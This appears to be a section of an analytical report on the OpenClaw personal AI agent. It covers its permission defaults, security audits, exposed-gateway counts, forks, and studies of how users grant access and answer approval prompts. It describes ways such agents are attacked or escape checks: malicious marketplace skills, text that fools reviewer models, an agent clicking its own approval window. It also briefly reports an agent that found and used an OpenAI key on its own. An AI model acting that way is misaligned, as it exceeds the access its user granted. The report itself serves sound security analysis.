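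In February 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw's security risk to a virus. But by May, the company was testing ClawPilot, a desktop environment based on OpenClaw, among its own staff under the name Project Lobster. These positions are consistent if Microsoft liked what the agent could do but disliked the conditions under which it ran. A company can run the same code with different defaults, on machines that its own administrators control.

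OpenClaw has moved in the opposite direction and added features that companies expect, including approval modes, several kinds of sandbox, a log of which tools ran, and roles for team members. According to OpenClaw, plugins can also run Codex, GitHub Copilot or Claude Code with the maker's own harness, so a person can message OpenClaw on Telegram and have Codex do the work.

The clearest example of convergence is the use of a second model to review commands, which OpenClaw does in `auto` mode, Hermes Agent in `smart` mode and Codex through an optional reviewer. Users of all three don't want to answer many questions about one task. All three also share a weakness, because text that misleads one language model may mislead another.

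OpenClaw's developers acknowledge that Claude Code, Codex and the open-source agent Goose also enforce approvals in the program's code, where the model can't simply ignore them. They don't claim that OpenClaw is ahead on enforcement in general.

These products now have similar controls, but their defaults still differ. Hermes Agent's review is on by default, while OpenClaw's is off. OpenClaw also applies no team role limits until an operator configures them. For people who don't trust each other, OpenClaw's developers still recommend separate gateways. An experimental tool, `openclaw fleet`, can now set these up, each in its own container with its own credentials.

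The United Nations University wrote that OpenClaw was designed for "exactly one user", and that this is right for a personal assistant but becomes a security failure in a large organisation. Adding roles afterwards doesn't fix this, because the team still shares one agent with one set of logins.

Approval prompts are hard to make reliable on a computer the agent can operate, because an agent that can take screenshots and click the mouse might find the approval window and click "Allow". On a Mac, OpenClaw now keeps its approval windows out of the agent's screenshots and blocks the agent's mouse and keyboard input while one is open. These protections cover OpenClaw's built-in controls but not browser automation or other companies' control software. If the operator doesn't trust the model, OpenClaw's developers advise against combining approval prompts with unrestricted control of the screen.

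### Criticism of OpenClaw 2.0

The Register, a British technology news site, reviewed version 2.0 the day after its release under the headline "OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire". Its main complaints were that the new shared sessions had no file or network boundaries, that OpenClaw stored passwords and keys unencrypted on disk, and that the sandbox was still off by default. The review acknowledged that installation was easier, but concluded that "it's not bringing security by default along with that accessibility".

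OpenClaw's developers don't dispute the point about shared sessions. OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode* applies the project's usual rule that people who share an agent must trust one another, and explains that the labels showing who owns a session are there for convenience. That is reasonable for two programmers working on the same code but less convincing for families, whom OpenClaw also invites to share an agent, because parents may trust a teenager without wanting them to see the mortgage papers.

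Encrypting stored passwords would protect them if somebody stole the disk or a copy of it, but probably not if an attacker controlled the agent. The gateway has to decrypt the passwords to use them, and on a default installation the agent's commands run under the same account as the gateway. IMDA made a similar point in the spring, when it warned that OpenClaw could read its own stored keys unless the sandbox was on.

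The complaint about the sandbox is therefore the most important, and as of November OpenClaw hadn't changed that default. The developers' own account of what OpenClaw doesn't claim to offer begins with the missing sandbox, and they recommend the command `openclaw sandbox explain`, which shows where an agent's commands will run. But users have to know that this is something to check, and version 2.0 was meant for people who would rather not think about such things.

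OpenClaw has done more about flaws in its code. The security company Trail of Bits examined the program as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet initiative and confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of OpenClaw's own post. Two were of high severity, sixteen medium and six low. OpenClaw fixed those that needed action, both in version 2026.8.1, which The Register reviewed, and in an older version that still receives updates.

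Several of the flaws involved permissions that were lost partway through a job. For example, when one agent passed part of its work to another, the first agent's limits did not always carry over. In other cases OpenClaw checked one thing and then acted on another. The auditors also recommended that a long-running task should lose access as soon as the operator withdraws it. These fixes make limits more reliable for operators who have set them, but do little for those who haven't. Without such limits, even a fully patched OpenClaw would run the command to delete "old-scans" without asking for approval.

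### What developers changed in OpenClaw's derivatives

Dissatisfied developers can also build their own version. More than 50 forks, rewrites and similar projects appeared within three months of OpenClaw's breakthrough. Li and colleagues classified them by six characteristics: architecture, security, tools, execution (how the agent organises its work), level of autonomy, and deployment (where it runs). They found that most changes were to security, execution and deployment. None replaced the skill marketplace with tools that use a standard protocol, even though hundreds of malicious skills had turned up in the marketplace.

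Li and colleagues conclude that developers were responding to OpenClaw's weaknesses. Two products provide some evidence for this. TrustClaw adds a sandbox and a safer way to log in to services, and Tencent's ClawPro adds the roles and central logins that large companies want.

The individual examples support the conclusion less well. The paper names eleven derivatives and records a change from one category to another for five of them.

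| Characteristic | Named derivatives that changed category | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 3 | ZeroClaw, TrustClaw, ClawPro |
| Architecture | 3 | ClawPro, Moltworker, Dr. Claw |
| Execution | 2 | Moltworker, Dr. Claw |
| Deployment | 1 | ClawPro |
| Tools | 0 | None |
| Level of autonomy | 0 | None |

Among these projects, architecture changed as often as security and more often than execution or deployment. The named examples don't show the pattern the paper reports, though the wider set of 50 may. The categories also leave out some of what matters for permissions. The paper counts ZeroClaw as a security improvement because of its programming language, but classifies NanoClaw mainly as a simplification, with no change in security, even though it uses containers.

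Other developers had different reasons. Nanobot is a compact rewrite in Python, PicoClaw is for small devices, and Kimi Claw connects OpenClaw to the models of the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A company can build a derivative to sell its own model without having any view on how much access an agent should have. A derivative isn't necessarily safer than OpenClaw. In tests by Wang and colleagues, QClaw carried out far more of the attackers' tasks than OpenClaw, although the two ran different models.

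The study shows that many developers were unhappy enough with some part of OpenClaw to write their own software, and that a few of them wanted tighter security. But developers are unusual users because they can read a configuration file, know what a sandbox is for, and may be building for a customer's security department. Someone who installs OpenClaw to find a boiler invoice chooses an agent by name and reputation, and gets the permissions that come with it. By late April 2026, the four most popular community derivatives had about 124,500 GitHub stars combined and OpenClaw had more than 360,000, but people who starred NanoClaw may have done so for its containers, its short code, or neither.

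## Who runs these agents and what access they grant

Nobody knows how many people use OpenClaw or Hermes Agent, because anyone can install either program without registering. Published figures measure other things, such as GitHub stars or gateways reachable from the public internet. There is even less data on how much access people give their agents, and it comes mainly from Reddit posts about OpenClaw, a laboratory study of 20 students, and Anthropic's figures on Claude Code, whose users can turn off approval prompts.

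### Stars, downloads and tokens

OpenClaw had more than 370,000 GitHub stars by August 2026, according to Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*. In May, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) ranked it sixth among all GitHub projects, while Li and colleagues say it has been the most-starred software project since 3 March. Both can be right, because several of GitHub's most popular projects are reading lists and courses rather than software.

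Nous Research's Hermes Agent had 240,035 stars in early September, including 15,253 gained in the previous 30 days. OpenClaw gained only about 10,000 between late April and mid-August, so Hermes Agent was probably attracting new attention faster by late summer.

Star counts are a poor measure of use. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, had about 30,000 stars in April but 34.5 million package downloads a month, and Li and colleagues count 400 companies that run it in production. Download counts are also imperfect, because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. Li and colleagues also report that OpenClaw has "zero Fortune 500 customers", but free software without a vendor has no customers in the usual sense, and an employee can install it without telling anyone.

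Li and colleagues also collected figures on OpenClaw from public trackers in April: 3 million monthly users, 30 million monthly website visitors, 2 million skill installations and 500,000 running copies. These figures don't fit together well, because they would mean six users for each copy of a personal agent. The paper also gives 500,000 as the number of copies visible from the internet, although a gateway with default settings isn't visible from outside. Someone probably mistook a count of visible copies for a count of all copies.

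Model usage is also a poor measure of how many people run these agents. By one estimate in the same paper, OpenClaw agents had processed trillions of tokens with more than 350 models, but an agent uses tokens even when nobody is talking to it. A Reddit user quoted by Ma and colleagues was paying for 48 heartbeat runs a day that only checked whether anything was scheduled.

### Where the figure of 500,000 exposed installations comes from

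An installation is *exposed* if anyone on the internet can reach its gateway, even if the gateway then asks for a password. The often-repeated figure of 500,000 exposed installations comes from a single search on 24 March 2026. During a conference interview, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks looked up OpenClaw on Censys, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found "almost half a million". VentureBeat, which published the interview, reports that Maor had found 230,000 a week earlier and about 6,300 in OpenClaw's first week. It does not give the search terms.

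VentureBeat put this figure at the top of a table, above 30,000 exposed installations "with security risks" and 15,200 that attackers could take over. The smaller numbers come from other companies' scans in January and February, although they look like parts of the larger one.

The figure of 30,000 exposed installations comes from the security company Bitsight. Cruz explains in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* that it includes every gateway that answered on OpenClaw's usual port (a numbered channel for network connections) on any day from 27 January to 8 February, whether or not the installation was risky.

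The 15,200 figure comes from another security company, SecurityScorecard. HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* reports it alongside the 42,900 internet addresses where SecurityScorecard had found exposed control pages, so an attacker could have taken over roughly a third of them. Compared with Maor's half a million, the same number looks like a reassuring 3 percent. Li and colleagues explicitly combine the two figures, writing that 15,000 "of" the 500,000 were exploitable.

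Other counts from the same winter also differ. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* searched for pages with the project's two previous names, a day after the last renaming. Hunt.io's *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) covers only gateways with the flaw that let a malicious web page take over an operator's access. SecurityScorecard's totals kept changing, perhaps because its public dashboard updates every 15 minutes, according to its *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*. On 31 March, the CyberDesserts blog post *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reported a much stricter Censys search than Maor's seems to have been.

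| Date in 2026 | Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Control pages titled "Moltbot" or "clawdbot" | 21,639 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | Different gateways seen on any day on the usual port | Over 30,000 |
| 3 February | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | Gateways with one serious flaw | Over 17,500 |
| February | SecurityScorecard, in HEAL Security | Gateways open to remote takeover | 15,200 |
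| February | SecurityScorecard, in CyberDesserts | All exposed gateways, at the peak | 135,000 |
| 24 March | Maor, in VentureBeat | Results of a Censys search with unpublished terms | Almost 500,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | Gateways that Censys recognised as OpenClaw and had contacted since 30 March | 63,070 |

The number of exposed gateways is very unlikely to have fallen by 87 percent in the last week of March. Maor's search may have included old records or pages that only resembled OpenClaw, but nobody can check without the search terms.

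CyberDesserts compares its own count with SecurityScorecard's peak and concludes that exposure halved in six weeks as operators reacted to the warnings. This is plausible, but the two numbers come from different scanners. Maor's numbers, taken at face value, show exposure doubling in one of those weeks. It is unclear from these scans whether exposure rose or fell in March.

The share of exposed gateways that were vulnerable depends even more on the definition. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives SecurityScorecard's figure as 63 percent of 40,214. According to Conscia, the independent researcher Maor Dayan found 42,665 gateways but had verified only 5,194 of them, or 12 percent, as vulnerable.

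These figures are not counts of users. One person can run several gateways, and some gateways belong to people who tried OpenClaw briefly and forgot to delete the server. The figures also exclude everyone who runs it at home with the default address.

### Why operators open the gateway

A gateway normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. The operators of the exposed gateways found in the scans had therefore changed this protective setting or worked around it, except for those using the container images.

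Cruz describes how this probably happens. Someone rents a server, for as little as five dollars, and wants to open the agent's control page from anywhere. They set the gateway to accept connections from other machines, but the browser shows an error because the connection isn't encrypted. The error message includes the name of a setting, `allowInsecureAuth`, that removes the error by skipping the check on which device is connecting. Other operators put the gateway behind a proxy, a program that forwards outside connections, which OpenClaw then treats as local. This can let anyone reach the agent without a password.

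Cruz inferred these motives from the settings and online tutorials, without interviewing the operators. The account is still believable because each step solves an immediate problem and none looks like a decision to let strangers in. Operators who used `allowInsecureAuth` still needed a password or token, though OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as one. Censys found that most gateways it could reach required a token.

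These operators were harder to identify. Bitsight matched the addresses to organisations and found most of them in the technology sector, which includes the hosting companies that rent servers to hobbyists. It also found some in health care, finance, government and insurance, where an exposed gateway is more likely to be inside an employer's network.

In February, a criminal offered access to a British chief executive's computer for 25,000 dollars and advertised the OpenClaw agent on it as the main selling point. According to VentureBeat, the offer included the executive's conversations with the agent, the company's production database, keys to a share-trading account, and personal details about family and money. The seller had reason to exaggerate, but the executive seems to have given one agent access to work, savings and private life.

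### The March 2026 wave in China

OpenClaw spread quickly in China in March 2026, and Chinese media called it the "lobster craze". Li and colleagues report that traffic from Chinese addresses rose by 1,436 percent in a month. OpenClaw grew from 250,829 stars on 3 March to 335,000 on 24 March, about 4,000 a day, and they attribute this acceleration to China.

China may not explain all of the growth in traffic. The figures also show traffic rising by 1,259 percent from Canada and 992 percent from Germany. China accounted for 12 percent of the total, about the same as India and less than the United States, at 16 percent.

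CyberDesserts cites press reports of mass installation events outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen, China, and of subsidies from the local governments of Shenzhen and Wuxi for companies that built on OpenClaw. On 11 March, the Chinese authorities told state-run enterprises and government agencies not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Bank employees had to declare existing installations for a security review, and the restrictions also covered personal phones connected to company networks.

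The restrictions did not apply to private companies and hobbyists. On 31 March, about half of the 63,070 gateways in CyberDesserts' count were on servers rented from three Chinese cloud companies: 14,000 at Tencent, about 12,000 at Alibaba and 5,400 at Baidu. These figures leave out people who installed OpenClaw on their own laptops, perhaps at one of those events. It is especially hard to say how much access those people meant to give, because a helper may have chosen the settings for them.

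### What Reddit users wrote about their agents

Ma and colleagues studied what people wrote on Reddit because scans can show that a gateway is open but not what its operator thinks about it. They collected all the posts and comments they could find that mentioned OpenClaw, Clawdbot or Moltbot between 31 January and 26 April 2026. There were 1,100,308, almost all of them comments.

A language model first picked out 187,479 posts in which people seemed to describe their own experience. The researchers then prompted GPT-5 mini to identify the main human value at stake in each post, such as privacy or affordability, the part of the agent involved, whether the user described the value as met, and the outcome. They analysed 73,093 posts that had a complete and valid set of labels, and sorted the 21 values into six groups.

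| Group | What the posts are about | Value met |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous operation | The user's own goals and peace of mind while the agent works | 77.3% |
| Reviewability | Whether users can see, approve and answer for what the agent does | 53.9% |
| Affordable operation | The money and resources it uses | 47.9% |
| Dependable operation | Whether it keeps working and can be repaired | 46.9% |
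| Bounded reach | What it may access, and who controls that | 44.4% |
| Equitable access | Who can use it at all | 42.8% |

Users were much happier with what the agent did on its own than with the limits on what it could reach. Part of the gap could arise because the two groups of posts discuss different parts of the agent, and hardly anyone is happy with some of those parts. To check this, Ma and colleagues calculated the rate each group would have if its posts were average for the parts they discussed. Posts about autonomous operation were 17 percentage points above their expected rate, and posts about bounded reach were almost 11 points below theirs.

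A value also counted as unmet if the user described it as threatened, so the 44.4 percent figure does not mean that the agent harmed the other 55.6 percent. Ma and colleagues found that users who wrote about risk mostly described access they had granted rather than damage they had suffered. One user was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools", a reason to grant less access.

Judging from the paper's figures, only about 7,200 posts, or one in ten, were mainly about limiting the agent's access, while 14 percent were mainly about affordability. This may mean that most users cared more about cost than access, or only that a surprising bill gives people more to write about than an agent that can read their files without their noticing.

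#### Widening access and setting limits first

Some users kept giving the agent more access. One was arranging a phone number for it and "access to a debit card". Another, who had no coding knowledge, wanted to know how to let it open programs and search the web by itself.

Others limited the agent before giving it any work. One user ran OpenClaw on Lightsail, Amazon's service for renting small servers, "to avoid it having access to my files". Another planned to use only local models for internal matters. Among posts about bounded reach, the value was met in 76.4 percent of those that reported how well a task had gone and 11.4 percent of those that reported a risk. Limits and useful work evidently went together for many of these users, though people who felt safe may have been more inclined to write about their successes.

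The study does not show how many users widened access and how many restricted it. These descriptions come from one researcher's closer reading of 240 excerpts, 40 for each group. The examples show that some users widened access and others restricted it, and the same person could well do both, for instance by running an agent on a separate server but giving it a debit card.

#### Approval prompts on Reddit

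Users did not object to approval itself. Posts about approval and human intervention described the value at stake as met in 67.7 percent of cases, compared with an overall average of 54.6 percent. One user required human approval for outgoing messages ("nothing sends without a human") and left the rest to the agent.

Users were annoyed by permission requests that were repetitive or that they couldn't see. One user's Mac mini kept showing permission requests for things the user had just asked for, which the user took as a sign of a faulty set-up. Another ran OpenClaw on a machine without a screen, where the approval windows never appeared, and had to keep a browser open elsewhere to authorise each step. Among posts whose main result was the work of supervising the agent, only 29.4 percent described the value as met.

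#### How far the Reddit figures can be trusted

The study's percentages are shares of posts, not users, and the researchers could not tell how many different people wrote the complaints. Reddit users who wrote about OpenClaw in its first months were early adopters, and they had more reason to post about very good or very bad experiences than about routine use. They also wrote before OpenClaw 2.0 made installation easier for everyone else.

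The coding adds some error. In a test on 50 posts, 90 percent of the posts the model classified as personal experience were classified correctly, and it identified 78 percent of all the posts about personal experience. For the second step, human coders checked 400 posts and found accuracy of at least 90 percent, with weaker results for some rare categories. But the coders could see the model's answers, and the researchers had used the same posts to write the coding rules.

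Users' posts can also be wrong about the software. Ma and colleagues repeat one user's mistaken claim that OpenClaw exposes its gateway to the whole internet by default when they recommend narrower defaults. Their recommendation still makes sense for shell commands.

### Twenty students and an email to a professor

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) observed twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech as each spent about 45 minutes on five tasks with OpenClaw. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a similar agent. The computer contained invented documents, and the agent could use a test email account.

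After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several points, including how successful it had been, how much they trusted it, and how much they would have liked it to ask before acting.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
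| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students' trust in the agent depended on the task. They were content to let it search a folder without asking, but nearly all of them wanted to approve the email. The difference between the email and each of the other tasks was statistically significant.

The wish for approval was weakest for the assignment check, which the researchers considered the most serious task because a student could hand in the wrong version, so the stakes do not explain the difference. In that task, the agent only gave advice, which the student could check before acting on it. Pochampally and colleagues suspect that the email differed because it went to another person and could not be unsent, but acknowledge that the two tasks differed in other ways too.

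The researchers call the students' reaction to the email *delegation regret*, meaning that a user accepts that the agent did the job well but regrets that it acted without separate permission. It differs from disappointment with a bad result and from surprise at an action the user doesn't understand. All 20 students named the missing preview or confirmation as a problem with the email task. In the scheduling task, eight were surprised that the agent had saved a file in their folder, although they found the schedule useful.

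The concept is useful, but the email is an imperfect example of it. The students rated the email the least successful of the five results, so the writing itself may explain some of the lost trust. They had also told the agent to send it. One student admitted this but still wanted a "guardrail" before the final step, so they could check the email for anything to add or leave out.

The study has other limits. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, with the email task second, so practice or novelty may have affected the ratings. After each task, the researchers asked what had been most confusing or risky, which invites people to think of a risk. They argue that real emails would have made the students more cautious, since even a message to a test account bothered them. That seems likely, though people may also become less careful after a few months without problems.

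At the end of the study, 18 of the 20 students considered OpenClaw riskier than an ordinary chatbot and 14 considered it more capable, but none refused to use it. Nine would use it only for low-risk personal tasks and seven for many everyday ones. The researchers had recruited the 20 from 64 students who filled in a questionnaire. Of those 64, only 6 percent preferred to delegate fully to an automated system and 5 percent preferred complete manual control. Most wanted something in between, which a single switch for all approvals can't provide.

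### What Claude Code users do with approval prompts

The students had no approval prompts to answer, so the study can't show how they would have responded after a hundred of them. As of the second half of 2026, nobody seems to have published such data for self-hosted agents. Li and colleagues write that most OpenClaw users choose "allow always", citing Microsoft but giving no number. The claim is doubtful because users who keep the default settings would never see that choice.

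Much better figures exist for Claude Code, because Anthropic can see how people use it. A February 2026 Anthropic study found that new users let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, according to Blockchain News. Some of them seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for mistakes.

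Claude Code required approval by default at the time. Anthropic notes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reprinted by The Greek Courier, that part of the increase may come from users setting up the product to suit them as they got to know it. The figures cover people who had signed up since 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day, so the most experienced group consists of very heavy users, who may have been less cautious from the start.

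Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. By June, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered Python or a similar program, which in practice permits almost anything. About 62 percent of users had at some point clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that bypasses permissions. A quarter of interactive sessions began in that bypass mode.

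A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, since most commands are harmless. To test whether people refuse dangerous ones, Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, showed them a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. A model that automatically reviews each action blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

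Real users may do better, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also published the result to justify a new default. But the decline over a session fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls *approval fatigue*, in which people stop reading what they approve.

On 14 August, Anthropic made the automatic reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, in place of manual mode, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. If Claude tried to delete the "old-scans" folder, the reviewer, which is a model, would normally allow or block the deletion before it ran.

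The same Claude Code users who approved 97 percent of individual actions rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude showed them. People can read a plan and form an opinion about it, as they can with an email to a professor, so these figures may not contradict the students, who wanted to approve an email more than anything else. A shell command is much harder to judge, especially after dozens of others, and OpenClaw's approval prompts mainly cover shell commands. An operator who turned them on to check outgoing emails would also have to approve or reject every unlisted command that searches a folder, and might soon be approving the emails just as quickly.

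## Do these agents show what users choose when unconstrained?

Many people took OpenClaw's rapid spread as evidence of what users want. "The demand is real," wrote Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, because people had seen what an unrestricted assistant could do. In Forrester's *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data*, an analyst warned security managers that "your users will not self-regulate". Remarks like these invite a broader inference, which needs four premises:

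1. Nothing outside the user limits how much access the agent gets.
2. Users in fact grant broad access.
3. They do so by choice, knowing what it means.
4. They resemble other people closely enough that others would choose the same.

If all four are true, people choose broad, lightly supervised agents when no vendor limits them.

### The case for the inference

OpenClaw was difficult to install in January 2026, and some of its first users bought a separate computer for it, even though products with stricter defaults were already available and easier to set up. What people spend money and effort on is usually better evidence of what they want than their answers to a survey.

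With this access, agents also did things that a stricter agent might not have done. Willison mentions one that bought its user a car by negotiating with several dealers over email. Another received a voice message, converted the audio to a different format, then found an OpenAI key and used it to transcribe the message.

The best evidence for the inference comes from Claude Code, a vendor product. It asked for approval by default, so the many users who bypassed the prompts or wrote broad permanent permissions had clearly chosen to do so. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed every shell command. The share with some rule of their own for shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. These users were mostly programmers at work.

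### What a choice can reveal

Economists call this kind of reasoning *revealed preference*. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*, Paul Samuelson (1938) proposed studying demand through what people buy, without assumptions about what goes on in their minds. If someone buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, they reveal that they prefer the first. A consistent buyer would not then choose the second basket when they could still afford the first.

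The two baskets here could be OpenClaw with and without approval prompts. Both are free, and one command switches between them. But an operator who doesn't know the prompts exist has chosen OpenClaw without choosing between the two settings.

*Default effects*, the tendency to keep whatever option applies if one does nothing, can be large. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that had required new employees to sign up for its retirement savings plan, then began enrolling them unless they objected. Participation was 49 percent among employees hired shortly before the change and 86 percent among those hired after it. Many of the new participants also kept the savings rate and fund the company had picked, a combination few earlier employees had chosen.

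A default can also match what most people want. For *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. Forty-two percent agreed when the default was not to donate, 82 percent stayed donors when the default was to donate, and 79 percent said yes when they had to answer without a default. The donor default came close to people's wishes and the non-donor default didn't, but nobody could have known that without the third group. OpenClaw's broad default could likewise be close to what its users would pick.

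In *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019), Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 such comparisons. The effect was fairly large on average but varied a lot. It was stronger when people took the default as a recommendation or felt that they already had the default option.

*How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), by John Beshears and colleagues, lists five signs that people's behaviour may be a poor guide to what they want: they choose passively, the choice is complex, they have little experience with it, others are marketing it to them, or the drawbacks come later than the benefits. All five applied to many OpenClaw users in early 2026. They could keep the defaults, the settings were complicated, the software was a few months old, enthusiastic posts promoted it, and users got a tidy inbox long before any data theft.

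### Is the user free of outside limits?

Users are almost unconstrained in the permissions they can give an agent on their own machine, but model providers, prices and online services still limit what the agent can do.

But operators can also find it hard to give an agent less access. Ramon Chavez, a daily user, writes in *OpenClaw: The Value-Security Tradeoff* that agents in sandboxes "break constantly" because they can't, for example, download software or work across folders. An operator who wanted a sandbox but gave up on it now runs an agent with full access. Their choice reflects the difficulty of sandboxing as much as the amount of access they wanted.

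The inference also relies on a contrast with vendor products, where the company's limits supposedly restrict what users can choose. Settings in those products don't reliably show users' preferences either. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) describes three settings for each tool in the Claude chatbot: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", an automatic reviewer could still approve some actions, and users could prevent this only by blocking the tool. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, users could not revoke access to a folder after granting it. A Claude user who granted broad permissions may therefore have wanted narrower ones that the product did not offer.

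### How much access do users grant?

Anyone who keeps OpenClaw's default settings grants it full system access, so the second premise is true of them in a narrow sense. What that access includes varies widely from user to user, and nobody has measured it.

Some users limit one kind of access but freely grant another. Willison, who had not yet dared to install OpenClaw, noticed that people were buying Mac minis to keep the agent from destroying their main computer, then connecting the agent to their private email. Such a person could count as evidence for or against the second premise, depending on whether one looks at their files or their email.

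In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that used Claude models through its API. About 80 percent of the actions seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent seemed to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible. A model made these judgements from limited information, and almost half of the actions were in software engineering. The figures suggest that unsupervised agents were not the norm among Anthropic's API customers, but they don't separate personal agents from those that companies run, so they don't show what OpenClaw's users did at home.

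### Did users choose the access knowingly?

An operator who considered approval prompts and rejected them has the same settings as one who never looked. OpenClaw's defenders could reply that users chose to install it and that it was known for broad access. ClawBeat's *I Gave OpenClaw Access to My Mac* (2026) summarises a test of a September version that displayed the words "Default (Full Access)". Anyone who saw this label had some warning. But a new user may also read "Default" as the developers' recommendation, and defaults are especially influential when people read them that way.

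#### Access comes bundled with usefulness

Many people who grant broad access may only want what the agent can do with it. "Every permission check you enforce on the agent makes it less useful," Chavez writes. The newsletter Things That Caught My Attention similarly argues that a really useful assistant needs huge amounts of personal data, and that people have long given up privacy for useful free tools.

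People who keep using OpenClaw presumably prefer the agent with its access to having no such agent, but they may not want the access itself. Similarly, someone who accepts a long commute in exchange for a garden prefers that combination to a flat in the centre, but few commuters would keep the commute if they could have the garden without it. The person who sent the voice message wanted an answer, and may not have cared whether the agent could use every key on the machine.

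Offering people an agent with less access that worked equally well would show whether they want the access itself. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) proposes one way to build such an agent. An agent asked to reply to one email would at first get only that message, its thread and permission to send the reply. It would need explicit approval for anything more. If operators tried this and switched back to full access even though the limited agent still completed their tasks, that would be good evidence for the third premise.

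#### Other reasons to install OpenClaw

Some people install OpenClaw to save money, keep their data at home or use whichever model they like, and the broad permissions come with it. Ma and colleagues' analysis of Reddit posts gives some idea of how common such reasons are. Autonomy was the most frequent value, at 19.9 percent, followed by dependability at 19.8 percent. Affordability and careful use of resources together made up 22.9 percent.

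The autonomy figure shows that many users cared about more than cost, but it may not support the inference. The researchers group autonomy under the user's own goals and state of mind while the agent works, so a post could count under autonomy because the agent helped the user get something done, even if the user approved every step.

Self-hosting for privacy is especially weak evidence that a user wants the agent to have broad access. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* argues that privacy depends less on running the agent locally than on how the operator manages its access, storage and extensions. If so, people who chose self-hosting for privacy have good reason to restrict the agent, and those who left it unrestricted may have thought that running it at home was enough to protect their privacy.

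#### Do users understand the risk?

Most users had probably heard that OpenClaw was risky. Its maintainers warned people about it, and 15 of the 20 students in the study by Pochampally and colleagues named security and unintended actions as a concern before using it. None of them ruled out using it afterwards. This supports the third premise, because people can knowingly accept a risk that others would avoid.

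The size of the risk is much harder to know. No operator can look up the chance that a malicious email will fool their agent this year. Even Summer Yue, who worked in AI alignment, didn't foresee that a larger inbox would cause the agent to lose an instruction.

Experience may not correct such mistakes. Willison applies the idea of *normalisation of deviance*, in which people who repeatedly get away with something dangerous come to regard it as normal. If an agent has a one in a thousand chance each day of leaking its user's mail, about nine in ten users will have seen nothing go wrong after 100 days. Many will feel safe enough to connect another account, even though the agent is no safer than when they started.

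#### Settings can change later

Operators may be experimenting when they grant permissions on the first day. One Reddit user who had helped others repair their installations observed that "the setups that survive" belonged to people who could explain in one sentence what their agent does. If that is typical, many operators start with an agent that can do everything and end up using it for one or two jobs. They may then remove the access it no longer needs, or forget that it still has that access.

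Others widen access over time, like the Reddit user with the debit card. There is evidence of both changes, but no record of how many operators made each one.

### Would other people choose the same?

The Forrester analyst liked the idea of OpenClaw and almost installed it, but could not find enough personal uses to justify "that level of access". Any data about OpenClaw's users therefore omits the analyst and everyone else who considered the access and declined. The remaining users are those who minded the access least or had the most to gain from it.

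A poll by the technology site Android Authority gives a rough idea of how many people might decline to give an agent full access to their computer. Horne (2026) reports in *Survey reveals where most of you draw the line* that 43 percent of respondents would refuse a language model this access for security reasons, and another 27 percent were not interested at all. About a quarter would allow it if it was properly secured, and less than 4 percent had no worries. Most of the votes were cast in February 2026.

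The poll doesn't represent the public, because the respondents were readers of articles about OpenClaw who chose to vote. The question was also hypothetical, and people often give away more privacy in practice than they say they would. Still, readers of a technology site are probably more open to such software than most people, and only a tiny minority of those who voted wanted the unconditional version.

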